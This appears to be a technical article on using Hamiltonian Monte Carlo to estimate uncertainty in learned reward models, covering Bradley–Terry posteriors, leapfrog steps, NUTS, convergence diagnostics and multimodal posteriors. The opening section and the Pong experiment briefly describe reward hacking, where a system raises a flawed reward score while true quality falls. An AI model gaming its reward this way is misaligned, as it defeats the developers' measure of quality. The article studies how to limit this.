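# Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Estimating Uncertainty in Learned Reward Models

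## Reward models and the posterior over their parameters

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives a numerical score to a response or a behaviour. Developers fit it to human judgements and then use its scores to train an AI system or to pick the best of several outputs. The scores are estimates from limited data, and ordinary training doesn't show how reliable each one is. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from a probability distribution over many variables. When it is applied to a reward model, each sample is a version of the model that fits the judgements, and the spread of scores across many samples measures the uncertainty.

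*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives two reasons to measure this uncertainty. First, a system trained hard against a flawed reward model can raise its score while its true quality falls (reward overoptimization, or reward hacking), and penalizing uncertain scores may limit this. Second, human labels are expensive, and a developer who can see where the scores are uncertain can buy labels there first.

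### From comparisons to a score

Human raters usually compare outputs, and the reward model learns to score them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced the deep-learning version of this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors picked the better clip, called a tie, or judged the two incomparable, and the team dropped the incomparable pairs. A typical answer took three to five seconds. The robot tasks needed about 700 answers each and the Atari games 5,500. The team chose comparisons over ratings because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

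For language models, the rater compares two responses to the same prompt, and the datasets have grown. *RewardUQ* trains on datasets of roughly 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and some of the networks it starts from had already been trained on about 26 million pairs.

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

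p(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 in A's favor raises that to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. Because the formula depends only on the gap, comparisons can't determine a constant added to every reward, no matter how many are collected.

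*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference in that number matters, and answers are independent and unaffected by who gives them. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. Christiano and colleagues addressed one weakness at the outset by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. A mistaken click on a pair with a reward gap of 10 adds about 10 units to the training loss under the plain formula but only about 3 with this change, so a few careless clicks have much less influence on the fit.

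Training then looks for the weights θ that make the recorded choices most probable. Write y⁺ for the preferred response in a pair and y⁻ for the other, and leave the prompt out of the notation. The usual cross-entropy loss over n pairs is

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r_θ(y⁺) − r_θ(y⁻)).

Gradient descent on L produces one setting of the weights, which is then used for all scoring. Another run from a different starting point might fit the comparisons equally well but score an unusual response differently, and we can't see that difference from a single run. Christiano and colleagues trained three predictors and sent raters the pairs on which they disagreed most. They called this "a crude approximation" to the uncertainty, and in some of their tasks, choosing pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random.

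### From the loss to a posterior

The Bayesian alternative keeps every setting of the weights and attaches a probability to each. It needs a prior p(θ), which states how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/λ for each weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the Bradley–Terry probability of every recorded choice, and the result is the posterior:

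p(θ|D) ∝ p(θ) ∏ σ(r_θ(y⁺) − r_θ(y⁻)),

where D stands for the comparisons and the product runs over all of them. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

U(θ) = −Σ log σ(r_θ(y⁺) − r_θ(y⁻)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + constant.

The sum is n times the ordinary loss L. The second term is the L2 penalty, or weight decay, often added to a loss to discourage large weights. Training with this penalty is therefore a search for the peak of a posterior.

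Training code averages the loss over the data, but the posterior needs the total. *RewardUQ*, for instance, adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the averaged loss, where a prior of variance 1/λ would call for (λ/2n)‖θ‖², with n the number of comparisons. This is harmless in training when λ is tuned on held-out data, because the tuning absorbs the factor of n. But a sampler run on the averaged loss would give 62,000 comparisons the combined weight of one, and the resulting distribution would be far too wide.

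HMC needs the gradient of U. Writing Δ for the reward gap r_θ(y⁺) − r_θ(y⁻) in each pair, it is

∇U(θ) = −Σ σ(−Δ) ∇Δ + λθ.

Pairs that the current weights already rank correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing to the gradient, since σ(−Δ) is close to zero. Backpropagation already computes these gradient terms during training, so moving from one best θ to a distribution over θ requires no new derivative, though it may require evaluating the existing one a great many times.

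### Too little data, or raters who disagree

The spread of the posterior measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and shrinks as more data arrives. In an experiment on the game of Pong, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward predictor only on comparisons gathered at the start of training, before the agent had learned to play. A program generated the labels from the true game score, so they contained no rater error. The predictor still captured only part of the true reward, because it had no comparisons from later play. Some agents trained against it learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

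Some uncertainty remains no matter how many labels one collects. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotators' answers in two public datasets. In one pair, about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, annotators split between a 356-word response and a 53-word one. More annotators would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't remove it. By a criterion that excludes cases where every annotator's preference was weak, annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreements came from differences in taste or vague prompts, and relatively few came from mistakes.

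A small calculation separates the two kinds of doubt. Suppose four raters judge a pair and split two against two, or four hundred raters split evenly. The best estimate of the reward gap is zero in both cases, and the predicted chance that the next rater prefers A is 50%. With a flat prior, though, the standard deviation of the posterior for the gap is roughly 2/√n, which is 1 for four labels and 0.1 for four hundred. The general version splits the variance of a label Y, equal to 1 when the rater prefers A:

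Var(Y) = Var_θ(p_θ) + E_θ[p_θ(1 − p_θ)],

where p_θ is the probability of preferring A under weights θ. The first term is the disagreement among plausible reward models, and it is the epistemic part. The second is the coin-flipping that remains within each of them.

Papers differ in how they separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* points out that under plain Bradley–Terry, all the noise is in the random draw of the preference label, so any uncertainty about the reward itself must be epistemic. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) instead represents ambiguity in the judgements with a separate random variable and epistemic uncertainty with random weights in the final layer.

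The formula also does not guarantee that a fitted model will reflect disagreement between people. A Bradley–Terry model can give two divisive responses nearly equal rewards, but Zhang and colleagues found that reward models picked winners on divided pairs about as decisively as on agreed ones, even when trained on every annotator's answer and not just the majority's. One published model with 27 billion parameters gave the response it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, compared with 84% on pairs where the annotators agreed on a winner. Posterior sampling does not fix this by itself, because every sampled θ still assigns each response the same score for all readers.

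### Sampling by random walk

The "∝" in the posterior omits a normalizing constant, the integral of prior times likelihood over every possible setting of the weights. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) calls this integral intractable for any non-trivial neural network, where θ may have millions or billions of components. Approximating it on a grid is infeasible even for far smaller models, since ten points per weight requires 10²⁰ evaluations for just twenty weights. Hardly any of those points would land in the narrow region that holds most of the probability, as Betancourt (2017) explains in *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*.

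Sampling avoids the need to compute the integral directly. Given a few hundred draws of θ from the posterior, one can score a response under each draw, then use the mean as the estimated reward and the standard deviation as the epistemic uncertainty.

Markov chain Monte Carlo produces such draws by generating each new θ from the previous one with a random rule. The rule makes the sequence, called a chain, visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. The oldest version, random-walk Metropolis, dates from a 1953 paper on simulating molecules. It adds a little Gaussian noise to every weight in the current θ to get a proposal θ′. If U(θ′) is lower than U(θ), the chain moves to θ′. If it is higher, the chain moves with probability exp(U(θ) − U(θ′)) and otherwise counts the current θ again. This acceptance rule uses only the ratio of the two posterior densities,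 so the unknown constant cancels.

This works well enough with a handful of weights. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, asked 15 licensed drivers to compare 100 pairs of simulated manoeuvres each. The reward in this phase was a weighted sum of four hand-written features: keeping to the lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding the other car. After every answer, the program updated the posterior over the four weights and sampled it with a variant of Metropolis. It then searched for two samples that were both probable and far apart, and showed the driver the best manoeuvre under each as the next pair to compare.

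This method becomes slow when the model has more weights. Accepting or rejecting each proposal requires the loss on the full dataset, which for 62,000 pairs means scoring 124,000 responses. The chain also needs many proposals, because the noise must be small and small random steps mostly cancel out. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2011) illustrates this with a two-variable distribution about ten times as wide in one direction as in the other. Steps much longer than the narrow width are usually rejected. Ten steps of that width would cross the long direction if they all pointed the same way, but their directions are random, so the typical distance covered after n steps grows only as √n, and the crossing takes about 100 accepted moves.

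Neal notes that very long jumps do about as well as HMC in this toy case, although 94% of them fail, because the few that succeed land somewhere quite new. This depends on the distribution being narrow in only one direction. In a high-dimensional space, as Betancourt explains, almost every direction away from a typical point leads to regions of negligible density, so long jumps practically never succeed and the steps have to be shorter.

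Andrieu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit convergence bounds for Metropolis Markov chains*, proved how Metropolis sampling slows as the number of weights, d, grows. When the posterior is smooth and U has a single bowl-shaped basin, the best proposal variance is proportional to 1/d. The spectral gap, which governs how quickly the chain's distribution stops depending on its starting point, then also falls as 1/d. A reward model with a million weights would therefore need on the order of a million proposals for each nearly independent sample. Each proposal also takes more computation as d grows, and Neal estimates that the total grows roughly as d². This is the favourable case, since a neural network's posterior is not guaranteed to have a single basin.

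Random-walk Metropolis uses the value of U but ignores its slope, even though training code routinely computes it. HMC uses the slope to make long moves in a consistent direction, and it already works for small reward functions. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) infers how a user weights several reward dimensions, plus a temperature that sets how strongly reward differences determine choices. It samples the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that sets its own trajectory lengths. The reward models in *RewardUQ* are built on language models with up to 32 billion parameters. Somewhere between these sizes, exact sampling starts to require too much compute, and even where it is feasible, it is unclear whether the samples are useful enough to justify the compute.

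## How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws a sample

HMC began in physics under the name Hybrid Monte Carlo. Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth introduced it in 1987 by combining the Metropolis acceptance rule with an older method that simulated molecules by following their motion under Newton's laws. They used it for calculations in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the particles inside protons and neutrons. Neal was the first to use it in statistics, applying it to neural networks in the 1990s.

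Neal pictures a puck sliding without friction over a surface whose height at each point θ is U(θ), the negative log posterior, so the surface is low where the posterior is high. The sampler pushes the puck in a random direction, lets it slide for a while, and proposes its final position. Because the moving puck can cross a valley and climb the far side, a proposal can be far from the starting point and still be plausible.

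### One iteration

Suppose the chain is at some θ with d weights. The sampler draws a momentum p, which consists of d independent numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The total energy, or Hamiltonian, is the height plus the energy of motion:

H(θ, p) = U(θ) + |p|²/2.

Since exp(−H) is the posterior density times a Gaussian density for p, anyone who can sample pairs (θ, p) in proportion to exp(−H) can throw the momenta away and keep posterior samples of θ. The equations of motion are

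dθ/dt = p and dp/dt = −∇U(θ).

The momentum moves the weights, and the slope of U changes the momentum. Nobody can solve these equations exactly for a neural network, so the sampler follows them approximately in leapfrog steps of size ε:

1. p ← p − (ε/2)∇U(θ)
2. θ ← θ + εp
3. p ← p − (ε/2)∇U(θ)

Each step reuses the gradient computed at the end of the previous step, so a trajectory of L steps takes about L gradient evaluations. For a reward model, each evaluation is a forward and backward pass over every comparison in the dataset.

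After L steps the sampler computes ΔH, the energy at the end minus the energy at the start, and accepts the new θ with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)). If it rejects, it records the old θ again as the next sample, as random-walk Metropolis does. Either way it discards the momentum and draws a new one for the next iteration.

### An example with one unknown

Take a single pair of responses and let θ be the reward gap between A and B. The prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and A has won three of four comparisons. Then

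U(θ) = θ²/2 − 3 log σ(θ) − log σ(−θ), and U′(θ) = θ − 3 + 4σ(θ).

The posterior peaks near 0.51 and has a standard deviation of roughly 0.7. (Without the prior, the best estimate would be log 3, about 1.10, the gap at which A wins 75% of the time.)

The sampler starts at θ = 0 with a momentum of 1 and a step size of 0.5. The slope at 0 is −1, so the first half-update raises the momentum to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The position moves to 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625. The slope there is 0.23, so the second half-update lowers the momentum to about 1.19. The energy falls from 3.273 to 3.246, so the sampler accepts the move with probability 1.

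Further steps with the same step size continue the trajectory:

| Leapfrog steps | θ | p | U(θ) | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.773 | 3.273 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 1.192 | 2.535 | 3.246 |
| 2 | 1.192 | 0.820 | 2.963 | 3.299 |
| 3 | 1.445 | 0.084 | 3.335 | 3.338 |
| 4 | 1.276 | −0.687 | 3.075 | 3.312 |

The puck runs through the bottom of the valley, slows as it climbs, and turns back after the third step. The height U changes a lot along the way, but H changes by less than 0.1. A sampler that proposed the point reached after three steps would accept it with probability exp(−0.066), or 94%.

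With a step size of 2 from the same start, one step lands at θ = 4 with a momentum of −2.93. The energy jumps to 16.36, so the acceptance probability is only about two in a million. The first half-update used only the slope at θ = 0, which points to the right, and did not include the steep rise in U between 0 and 4.

### Why distant proposals pass the test

The exact equations of motion keep H constant, because its rate of change is ∇U·p − p·∇U = 0. Every proposal would therefore be accepted, however far it had travelled. The leapfrog rule conserves H only approximately, but its errors usually stay bounded along the trajectory, as they do in the table. Euler's method, the textbook way of solving such equations, does much worse. In Neal's simulation of a one-dimensional Gaussian with a step size of 0.3, Euler's method spirals off to infinity, while the leapfrog path is indistinguishable from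 the true one.

Low energy error keeps the acceptance rate high. Sampling from the right distribution requires two other properties, and the leapfrog rule satisfies both exactly, at any step size.

One property is reversibility. If we flip the sign of the momentum at the end of the first step above and apply another step, we go from (0.625, −1.192) back to (0, −1), which is the starting point with its momentum flipped. The other property is preservation of volume. Each of the three updates shifts either θ or p by an amount that depends only on the other, so a small cloud of starting points may change shape but keeps the same volume in the space of (θ, p) pairs. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) explains that without this property, the acceptance probability would need to include the determinant of the map's Jacobian matrix. For a model with a million weights, that matrix has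 two million rows.

Given both properties, the example shows why an iteration leaves the posterior unchanged. The starting point has density proportional to exp(−3.273), and the sampler always accepts the move from there to 0.625. The reverse move starts from a density proportional to exp(−3.246), and the sampler accepts it with probability exp(−0.027) because it raises the energy. The product is again exp(−3.273), so probability flows equally in both directions. The same holds for every pair of points that a trajectory connects. Therefore, if θ has the posterior distribution before an iteration, it also has it afterwards. This is true even when the leapfrog approximation is crude, since the crudeness only lowers the acceptance rate.

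Redrawing the momentum at random changes the total energy H, which lets the chain reach less probable values of θ as often as it should. If the sampler kept the old momentum, H would be nearly constant for the whole run, and because |p|²/2 can't be negative, U could never rise much above the initial H. In the example, exact motion from the same start would keep θ between about −0.37 and 1.41 and miss roughly a fifth of the posterior.

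### Step size, trajectory length and mass

Neal shows that leapfrog trajectories for a Gaussian with standard deviation s are stable if the step size ε is below 2s. Above that, the energy error grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the example, U has a curvature of 2 at θ = 0, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.71. The local limit is therefore about 1.41, and a step size of 2 is well above it. With many weights, the limit depends on the narrowest direction of the posterior.

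Neal worries about posteriors where the stability limit on the step size ε varies by region. If the limit were the same everywhere, rejections would quickly reveal a step size that was too large. When it varies, a run that starts where the limit is high can appear to work well with a step size that is too large for another region. The run may then never enter that region, even if much of the probability lies there. Choosing ε at random for each trajectory helps somewhat, since some of the steps will be small enough.

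Trajectory length matters just as much. If trajectories are too short, the chain behaves like a random walk, because each new momentum is drawn independently of the last direction. If they are too long, the puck turns around and the extra steps carry it back towards its start. With a length between these extremes, the chain explores much faster than a random walk. In Neal's long, narrow two-variable distribution, leapfrog steps keep moving in the same direction, so the distance covered grows in proportion to the number of steps, and a crossing takes on the order of 10 steps instead of the 100 a random walk needs.

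Hoffman and Gelman (2011), in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, removed the need to choose the length by hand. Their sampler, NUTS, detects when further motion would reduce the distance from the starting point θ₀. For a current state (θ, p), this happens when (θ − θ₀)·p becomes negative. In the table, it happens at the fourth step.

Stopping as soon as the path turns back would give wrong answers, because a trajectory started from the end point might stop somewhere else, which breaks reversibility. NUTS avoids this by extending the path by one step, then two, then four, and so on, choosing at random each time whether to go forwards or backwards in time. It stops doubling when the whole path, or one of the balanced segments it is built from, starts to turn back on itself. It then picks the next sample from the points visited, leaving out any from which the same procedure could not have produced the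 same path. NUTS needs about one gradient evaluation per point on the path, but the number of weight vectors it holds in memory is only proportional to the number of doublings.

Hoffman and Gelman also automated the choice of step size, ε. During warm-up, their method adjusts ε until the average acceptance probability reaches a chosen target. It then fixes ε, because continued adjustment could distort the distribution. Betancourt gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the usual range for the acceptance target. Hoffman and Gelman report that NUTS was at least as efficient as well-tuned HMC, even without counting the runs needed to tune HMC.

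The last setting is the mass matrix M. In general, the energy of motion is pᵀM⁻¹p/2, with p drawn from a Gaussian with covariance M. The version above sets M to the identity, which treats all directions alike. In a reward model, the comparisons may tightly constrain some combinations of weights and barely constrain others beyond the prior. A single step size then has to be small enough for the most tightly constrained combination. Betancourt recommends setting M⁻¹ to the covariance of the posterior, which the sampler estimates from its own draws during warm-up. This has the same effect as rescaling and rotating the weights until the posterior is about equally wide in every direction.

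For a million weights, though, a full matrix has 10¹² entries, so large problems usually have to use a diagonal M, which can correct for differences in scale but not for correlations. No fixed matrix helps when the shape of the posterior changes from place to place, so Riemannian HMC lets M depend on θ, which requires more computation per step.

### Checking the chains

A run produces a list of θ values whether or not the chain has explored the posterior, so users rely on diagnostics to check. These can all reveal a failure, but none can prove that the chain has explored the posterior. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) calls the diagnosis of convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

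R-hat is the most widely used check. It needs several chains, started from different places, and one number to monitor, such as the reward gap for a particular pair of responses. Let W be the average variance within a chain, N the number of draws per chain, and V the variance of the chain averages. Then

R̂ = √[((N − 1)/N · W + V) / W].

Standard practice is to split each chain in half before computing R̂ and treat the halves as separate chains, which exposes a chain that is still drifting. For two long chains with the same spread, R̂ is then about 1.15 if their averages differ by one standard deviation, and 1.01 if they differ by a quarter of a standard deviation.

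For many years the usual threshold for R̂ was 1.1, at which those two averages could lie almost 0.8 standard deviations apart. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend 1.01 and at least four chains. They also found that the traditional R̂ can miss failures. In one simulation, they ran four chains of 1,000 draws and gave one chain a third of the others' variance, as if it had never reached the tails. R̂ stayed well below 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions because the chains' averages agreed. Their version catches this case because it uses the ranks of the draws and also compares how far the draws lie from the centre. Moins and colleagues compute R̂ separately at different quantiles, which detects some failures that the other versions miss.

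Comparing chains can't reveal a region that all of them have missed. If all four chains start near the same trained weights and never leave that neighbourhood, their samples will be similar. Spreading out the starting points reduces this risk but can't remove it when the posterior has many separated modes.

The second check is the effective sample size. Successive draws resemble each other, so N draws carry less information than N independent ones. If ρₖ is the correlation between draws k iterations apart, then

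ESS = N / (1 + 2Σρₖ).

If the correlation between successive draws is 0.9 and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each further iteration between them, N draws have an effective sample size (ESS) of N/19, so 1,000 draws estimate a mean about as precisely as 53 independent draws would. The standard error of an estimated mean is the posterior standard deviation divided by √ESS. Vehtari and colleagues recommend an ESS above 400, which keeps that error below 5% of the posterior standard deviation.

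ESS computed from one chain can be badly wrong when the distribution has separated modes, because the chain may move freely inside the one mode it has found and so have a high ESS. When Vehtari and colleagues' formula combines several chains stuck in different modes, the ESS drops to roughly the number of modes found, which is a much better warning. ESS also depends on the quantity being estimated. A chain can estimate the mean reward well and the 5th percentile poorly, so a developer who plans to penalize uncertain responses by using a low percentile should check the ESS for that percentile.

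HMC has a third diagnostic that random-walk Metropolis lacks. When a trajectory enters a region too sharply curved for the step size, its energy rises sharply within a few steps, and software flags this as a divergent transition. Betancourt advises treating the estimates as suspect if any transition diverges. A smaller step size fixes mild cases. If divergences persist, the model needs a stronger prior or a different choice of variables. Only trajectories that come close to the sharply curved region can diverge, so a run without divergences may never have come near it.

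The chain can also drift slowly between energy levels, because each fresh momentum changes H by a limited amount and U may vary far more than that across the posterior. Neal gives an example that would apply to a reward model whose prior variance is unknown. If that variance is uncertain by a factor of four and governs 1,000 weights, the typical value of U ranges over about 693 units, with a standard deviation of 200, while one momentum draw changes U by about 11. The chain then needs about 320 iterations for each independent sample, however well the trajectories are tuned. Betancourt's diagnostic for this divides the average squared change in energy between iterations by the overall variance of the energy, and values below 0.3 have indicated problems in practice. For neural networks, Neal held the prior variances fixed during each HMC move and updated them separately.

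### What more dimensions cost

Random-walk Metropolis slows down in proportion to the number of weights. HMC does better, for reasons that depend on where the probability lies in a high-dimensional space. The density is highest at the peak, but there is very little volume near the peak and much more further out. Most of the probability lies where these two effects balance, in a thin region called the typical set. For a Gaussian with variance 1 in each of d dimensions, draws lie about √d from the centre, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. In a million dimensions, they lie about 1,000 from the centre and practically never closer than 995. The best-fitting weights, which ordinary training looks for, are therefore very unlike a typical draw from the posterior.

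Following the gradient alone would take the chain out of the typical set and toward the peak. Betancourt compares this to a satellite, which would fall to the planet from rest but stays in orbit if it has enough sideways momentum. Momentum likewise keeps HMC trajectories moving through the typical set, and each new momentum moves them to a slightly different orbit.

Redrawing the momentum also helps the sampler explore efficiently in high dimensions. In d dimensions, U typically varies over a range proportional to √d. A random-walk step can change U by only about 1 unit, so exploring that range takes on the order of d accepted steps. A fresh momentum draw changes the kinetic energy by an amount that grows as √d, and the trajectory then converts about half of that change into a change in U, so a few iterations can be enough to explore the range at any d.

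The leapfrog error does get worse with dimension. If a posterior has d independent, identical coordinates, each coordinate follows its own motion and adds its own error to H, but a single accept-or-reject decision covers them all. The errors add up, so the step size has to shrink as d grows.

How fast it has to shrink follows from a short argument that Neal adapts from the physicist Michael Creutz. Over a trajectory of fixed duration, the error δ from one coordinate is of order ε². For a chain in equilibrium, the average of exp(−δ) is exactly 1. Expanding the exponential gives

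1 ≈ 1 − E[δ] + E[δ²]/2, so E[δ] ≈ E[δ²]/2.

Positive and negative errors nearly cancel, so the average error is of order ε⁴, much smaller than the typical error. Over d coordinates, the total average error is of order dε⁴. To keep this total constant as d grows, ε must shrink as d^(−1/4), so the number of steps in a trajectory of fixed duration grows as d^(1/4).

Beskos, Pillai and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* and compared the result with earlier ones for two other samplers. Langevin proposals are the special case of HMC with one leapfrog step per momentum draw.

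| Sampler | Steps per nearly independent sample | Increase from 100 weights to 1,000,000 | Best acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | d^(1/4) | 10 times | 0.651 |
| Langevin | d^(1/3) | 22 times | 0.574 |
| Random walk | d | 10,000 times | 0.234 |

The constants in front of these growth rates depend on the posterior. Each step also takes more computation in a larger model. If the computation for a gradient is proportional to d, the total grows as d^(5/4) for HMC and as d² for the random walk.

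The acceptance rates apply in the limit of infinite d. In a test on 100,000 independent Gaussian coordinates, Beskos and colleagues gave HMC 30 seconds per run, repeated each setting 120 times, and found that the best rate was still somewhat above 0.651. They also show that more accurate integration rules would reduce the exponent further, to 1/8 for a fourth-order rule. Betancourt cautions that such rules add extra settings and that choosing them poorly can cancel the gain.

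### Narrow and wide directions

The coordinates of real posteriors differ in width, which can increase the computation HMC needs far more than dimension does. Neal tested HMC on a Gaussian with 100 independent variables whose standard deviations ran from 0.01 to 1.00. The narrowest variable limited the step size to about 0.013, so HMC needed trajectories of 150 steps to explore the widest. It rejected 13% of its proposals. For the same amount of computation, the errors in its estimates of most means were about ten times smaller than those of random-walk Metropolis.

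In the same test, holding the step size at exactly 0.013 made every trajectory last 1.95 time units. This is almost exactly one full oscillation for a variable with a standard deviation of 0.31, so such a variable ended each trajectory almost where it started. Varying the step size by 20% either way solved the problem.

Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis (2026), in *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms*, calculate how unequal widths affect the step size of samplers that take one step per proposal. If the widths are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/d, the step size for Langevin proposals must shrink as d^(−7/6), compared with d^(−1/6) for equal widths. Neal's stability limit implies a similar reduction for HMC. The step must be smaller than 2/d, so the number of steps needed to cross the widest direction grows in proportion to d instead of d^(1/4).

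In Dobson and colleagues' setting, a mass matrix that matches the widths removes this penalty completely, whatever the widths are. That result assumes independent coordinates with known, constant widths. A neural network's posterior meets none of these assumptions, so a diagonal matrix estimated during warm-up will recover only part of the benefit.

### What the scaling theory takes for granted

The d^(1/4) result assumes that the posterior consists of independent, identical parts, and reward models meet these assumptions to different degrees. HMC with an identity mass matrix performs the same after any rotation of the weights, so the result also covers correlated posteriors that a rotation would turn into such parts. It doesn't cover weights that interact in more complicated ways, as weights in successive layers of a network do.

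Beskos and colleagues also require U to be smooth. Their proof assumes that U has four continuous derivatives and that the second to fourth are bounded, so U grows no faster than a quadratic. Bradley–Terry loss with a Gaussian prior meets these conditions if the reward is linear in its weights, but may not if the reward is a deep network. In a plain three-layer network, doubling all the weights can multiply a reward gap by eight, and the loss on a misranked pair grows with the gap. Where U rises faster than a quadratic, a fixed step size becomes unstable far enough from the centre. ReLU networks also fail the smoothness condition, because the slope of a ReLU unit jumps when the unit switches on.

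The theory describes a chain that has already reached equilibrium. It does not bound how long the chain takes to get there from a bad starting point, or to cross between separated modes. Neal observes that HMC handles isolated modes no better than other samplers that move locally.

High dimension alone does not make HMC impractical. Under the idealized theory, going from a hundred weights to a million multiplies the number of leapfrog steps by ten, which is manageable. Sampling a reward model's weights is harder when the posterior is much wider in some directions than in others, when its curvature varies from place to place, or when barriers separate its modes. Each step also requires a full-data gradient, and for a large network this computation can be prohibitive even when the number of steps is modest.

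## Many modes and equivalent weights

A neural network's posterior usually has many peaks, and a chain that starts near one of them may never reach the others. Many of these peaks represent the same reward function with different weights, so missing them doesn't affect the estimated reward uncertainty, but others may rank responses differently. The comparison data also leave the likelihood flat along some directions in weight space, where only the prior constrains the weights.

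### Copies of the same function

Consider a reward with two hidden units,

r(x) = v₁ tanh(w₁·x) + v₂ tanh(w₂·x),

where x holds the features of a prompt and response. Swapping (v₁, w₁) with (v₂, w₂) changes the weights but not the reward of any response. Flipping the signs of both v₁ and w₁ doesn't change it either, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). With two orderings and four choices of sign, eight settings of the weights give the same function. A layer of 50 tanh units has 50!·2⁵⁰ such settings, about 3 × 10⁷⁹. For 128 units, Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, put the number at 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴, and the counts for successive layers multiply.

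Every copy fits the comparisons equally well and, if the prior is the same for all weights, has the same posterior density. Averages of the weights are then useless. In the example, w₁ and −w₁ are equally plausible, so the posterior mean of each weight is zero, and a network with those mean weights would give every response a reward of zero. Averaging the scores instead of the weights avoids this.

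ReLU units have a different symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged, so the equivalent settings form a continuous curve. A Gaussian prior varies along that curve. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) shows that for one incoming and one outgoing weight with a fixed product, the prior density is highest where the two are equal in size.

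A reward that is linear in fixed features has no hidden units to permute. Its Bradley–Terry posterior under a Gaussian prior has exactly one peak because both terms of U are convex.

### Modes that compute different functions

Removing equivalent copies of the weights can still leave more than one mode. Wiese and colleagues fitted a network with three tanh units to small regression datasets and then mapped every posterior sample to a single copy. This left one mode on one dataset and three on another, where each mode corresponded to a different curve through the data. They attribute the three modes to the network's limited capacity.

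Something similar could happen in a reward model. Suppose longer responses in the training data also tend to cite more sources. A small network might fit the comparisons by rewarding length or by rewarding citations. If every blend of the two fits worse, the posterior has two modes that rank most training pairs the same way but score a long response with no citations differently.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

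Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons can't determine a constant added to the rewards of all responses to that prompt. This constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

The simplest case is a bias b added to the network's output. It cancels from every reward gap, so its posterior is identical to its prior no matter how many comparisons one collects. HMC samples b easily because the likelihood is flat in b, but the samples are easy to misread. If b has a prior variance of 1, every raw reward has a standard deviation of at least 1, even when the comparisons settle the ranking completely. A developer who penalized responses by that standard deviation would be penalizing them for uncertainty about an arbitrary constant. Subtracting the reward of a fixed reference response to the same prompt, under each sample, removes the constant.

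For a fixed list of items, one can remove the constant before sampling. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) forces the scores of 50 items to sum to zero and uses a Gaussian prior under which the difference between any two scores has a variance of 1.

Large networks have many more flat directions. With a million weights and 62,000 comparisons, small changes to the weights can alter the reward gaps in at most 62,000 independent ways, so at least 938,000 directions leave every one of these gaps unchanged to first order. Kobialka and colleagues use a Gaussian approximation around a good fit to show that the posterior keeps the prior's full variance along such directions. Unlike the bias, many of these directions can change the reward gaps between new responses, and that variation is part of the epistemic uncertainty to be measured.

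### Why gradients don't carry a chain across

Take a posterior over one weight that consists of two equal Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −a and +a. Up to a constant,

U(θ) = θ²/2 − log cosh(aθ), with slope θ − a tanh(aθ).

Suppose a = 4 and the chain is near +4. At θ = 2, halfway to the midpoint, the slope is within one part in a million of −2, its value if the other Gaussian did not exist. The slope pushes the puck back towards +4 here and almost everywhere else between the midpoint and the peak. Only momentum can carry the puck over the hill at θ = 0, whose top is about a²/2 − log 2 above the valley floor.

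Near a Gaussian peak, the puck's height above the floor and its energy of motion are each half the square of a standard normal variable. Their sum exceeds any level h with probability e^(−h). The probability that a trajectory has enough energy to cross is therefore about

exp(−(a²/2 − log 2)) = 2e^(−a²/2).

This happens about once in 1,500 trajectories at a = 4 and about once in 33 million at a = 6. Extra dimensions don't help. If both Gaussians have variance 1 in each of a million dimensions, the puck has an average kinetic energy of 500,000, but only 0.5 of it is along the line between the two centres, and none of the rest flows into that direction.

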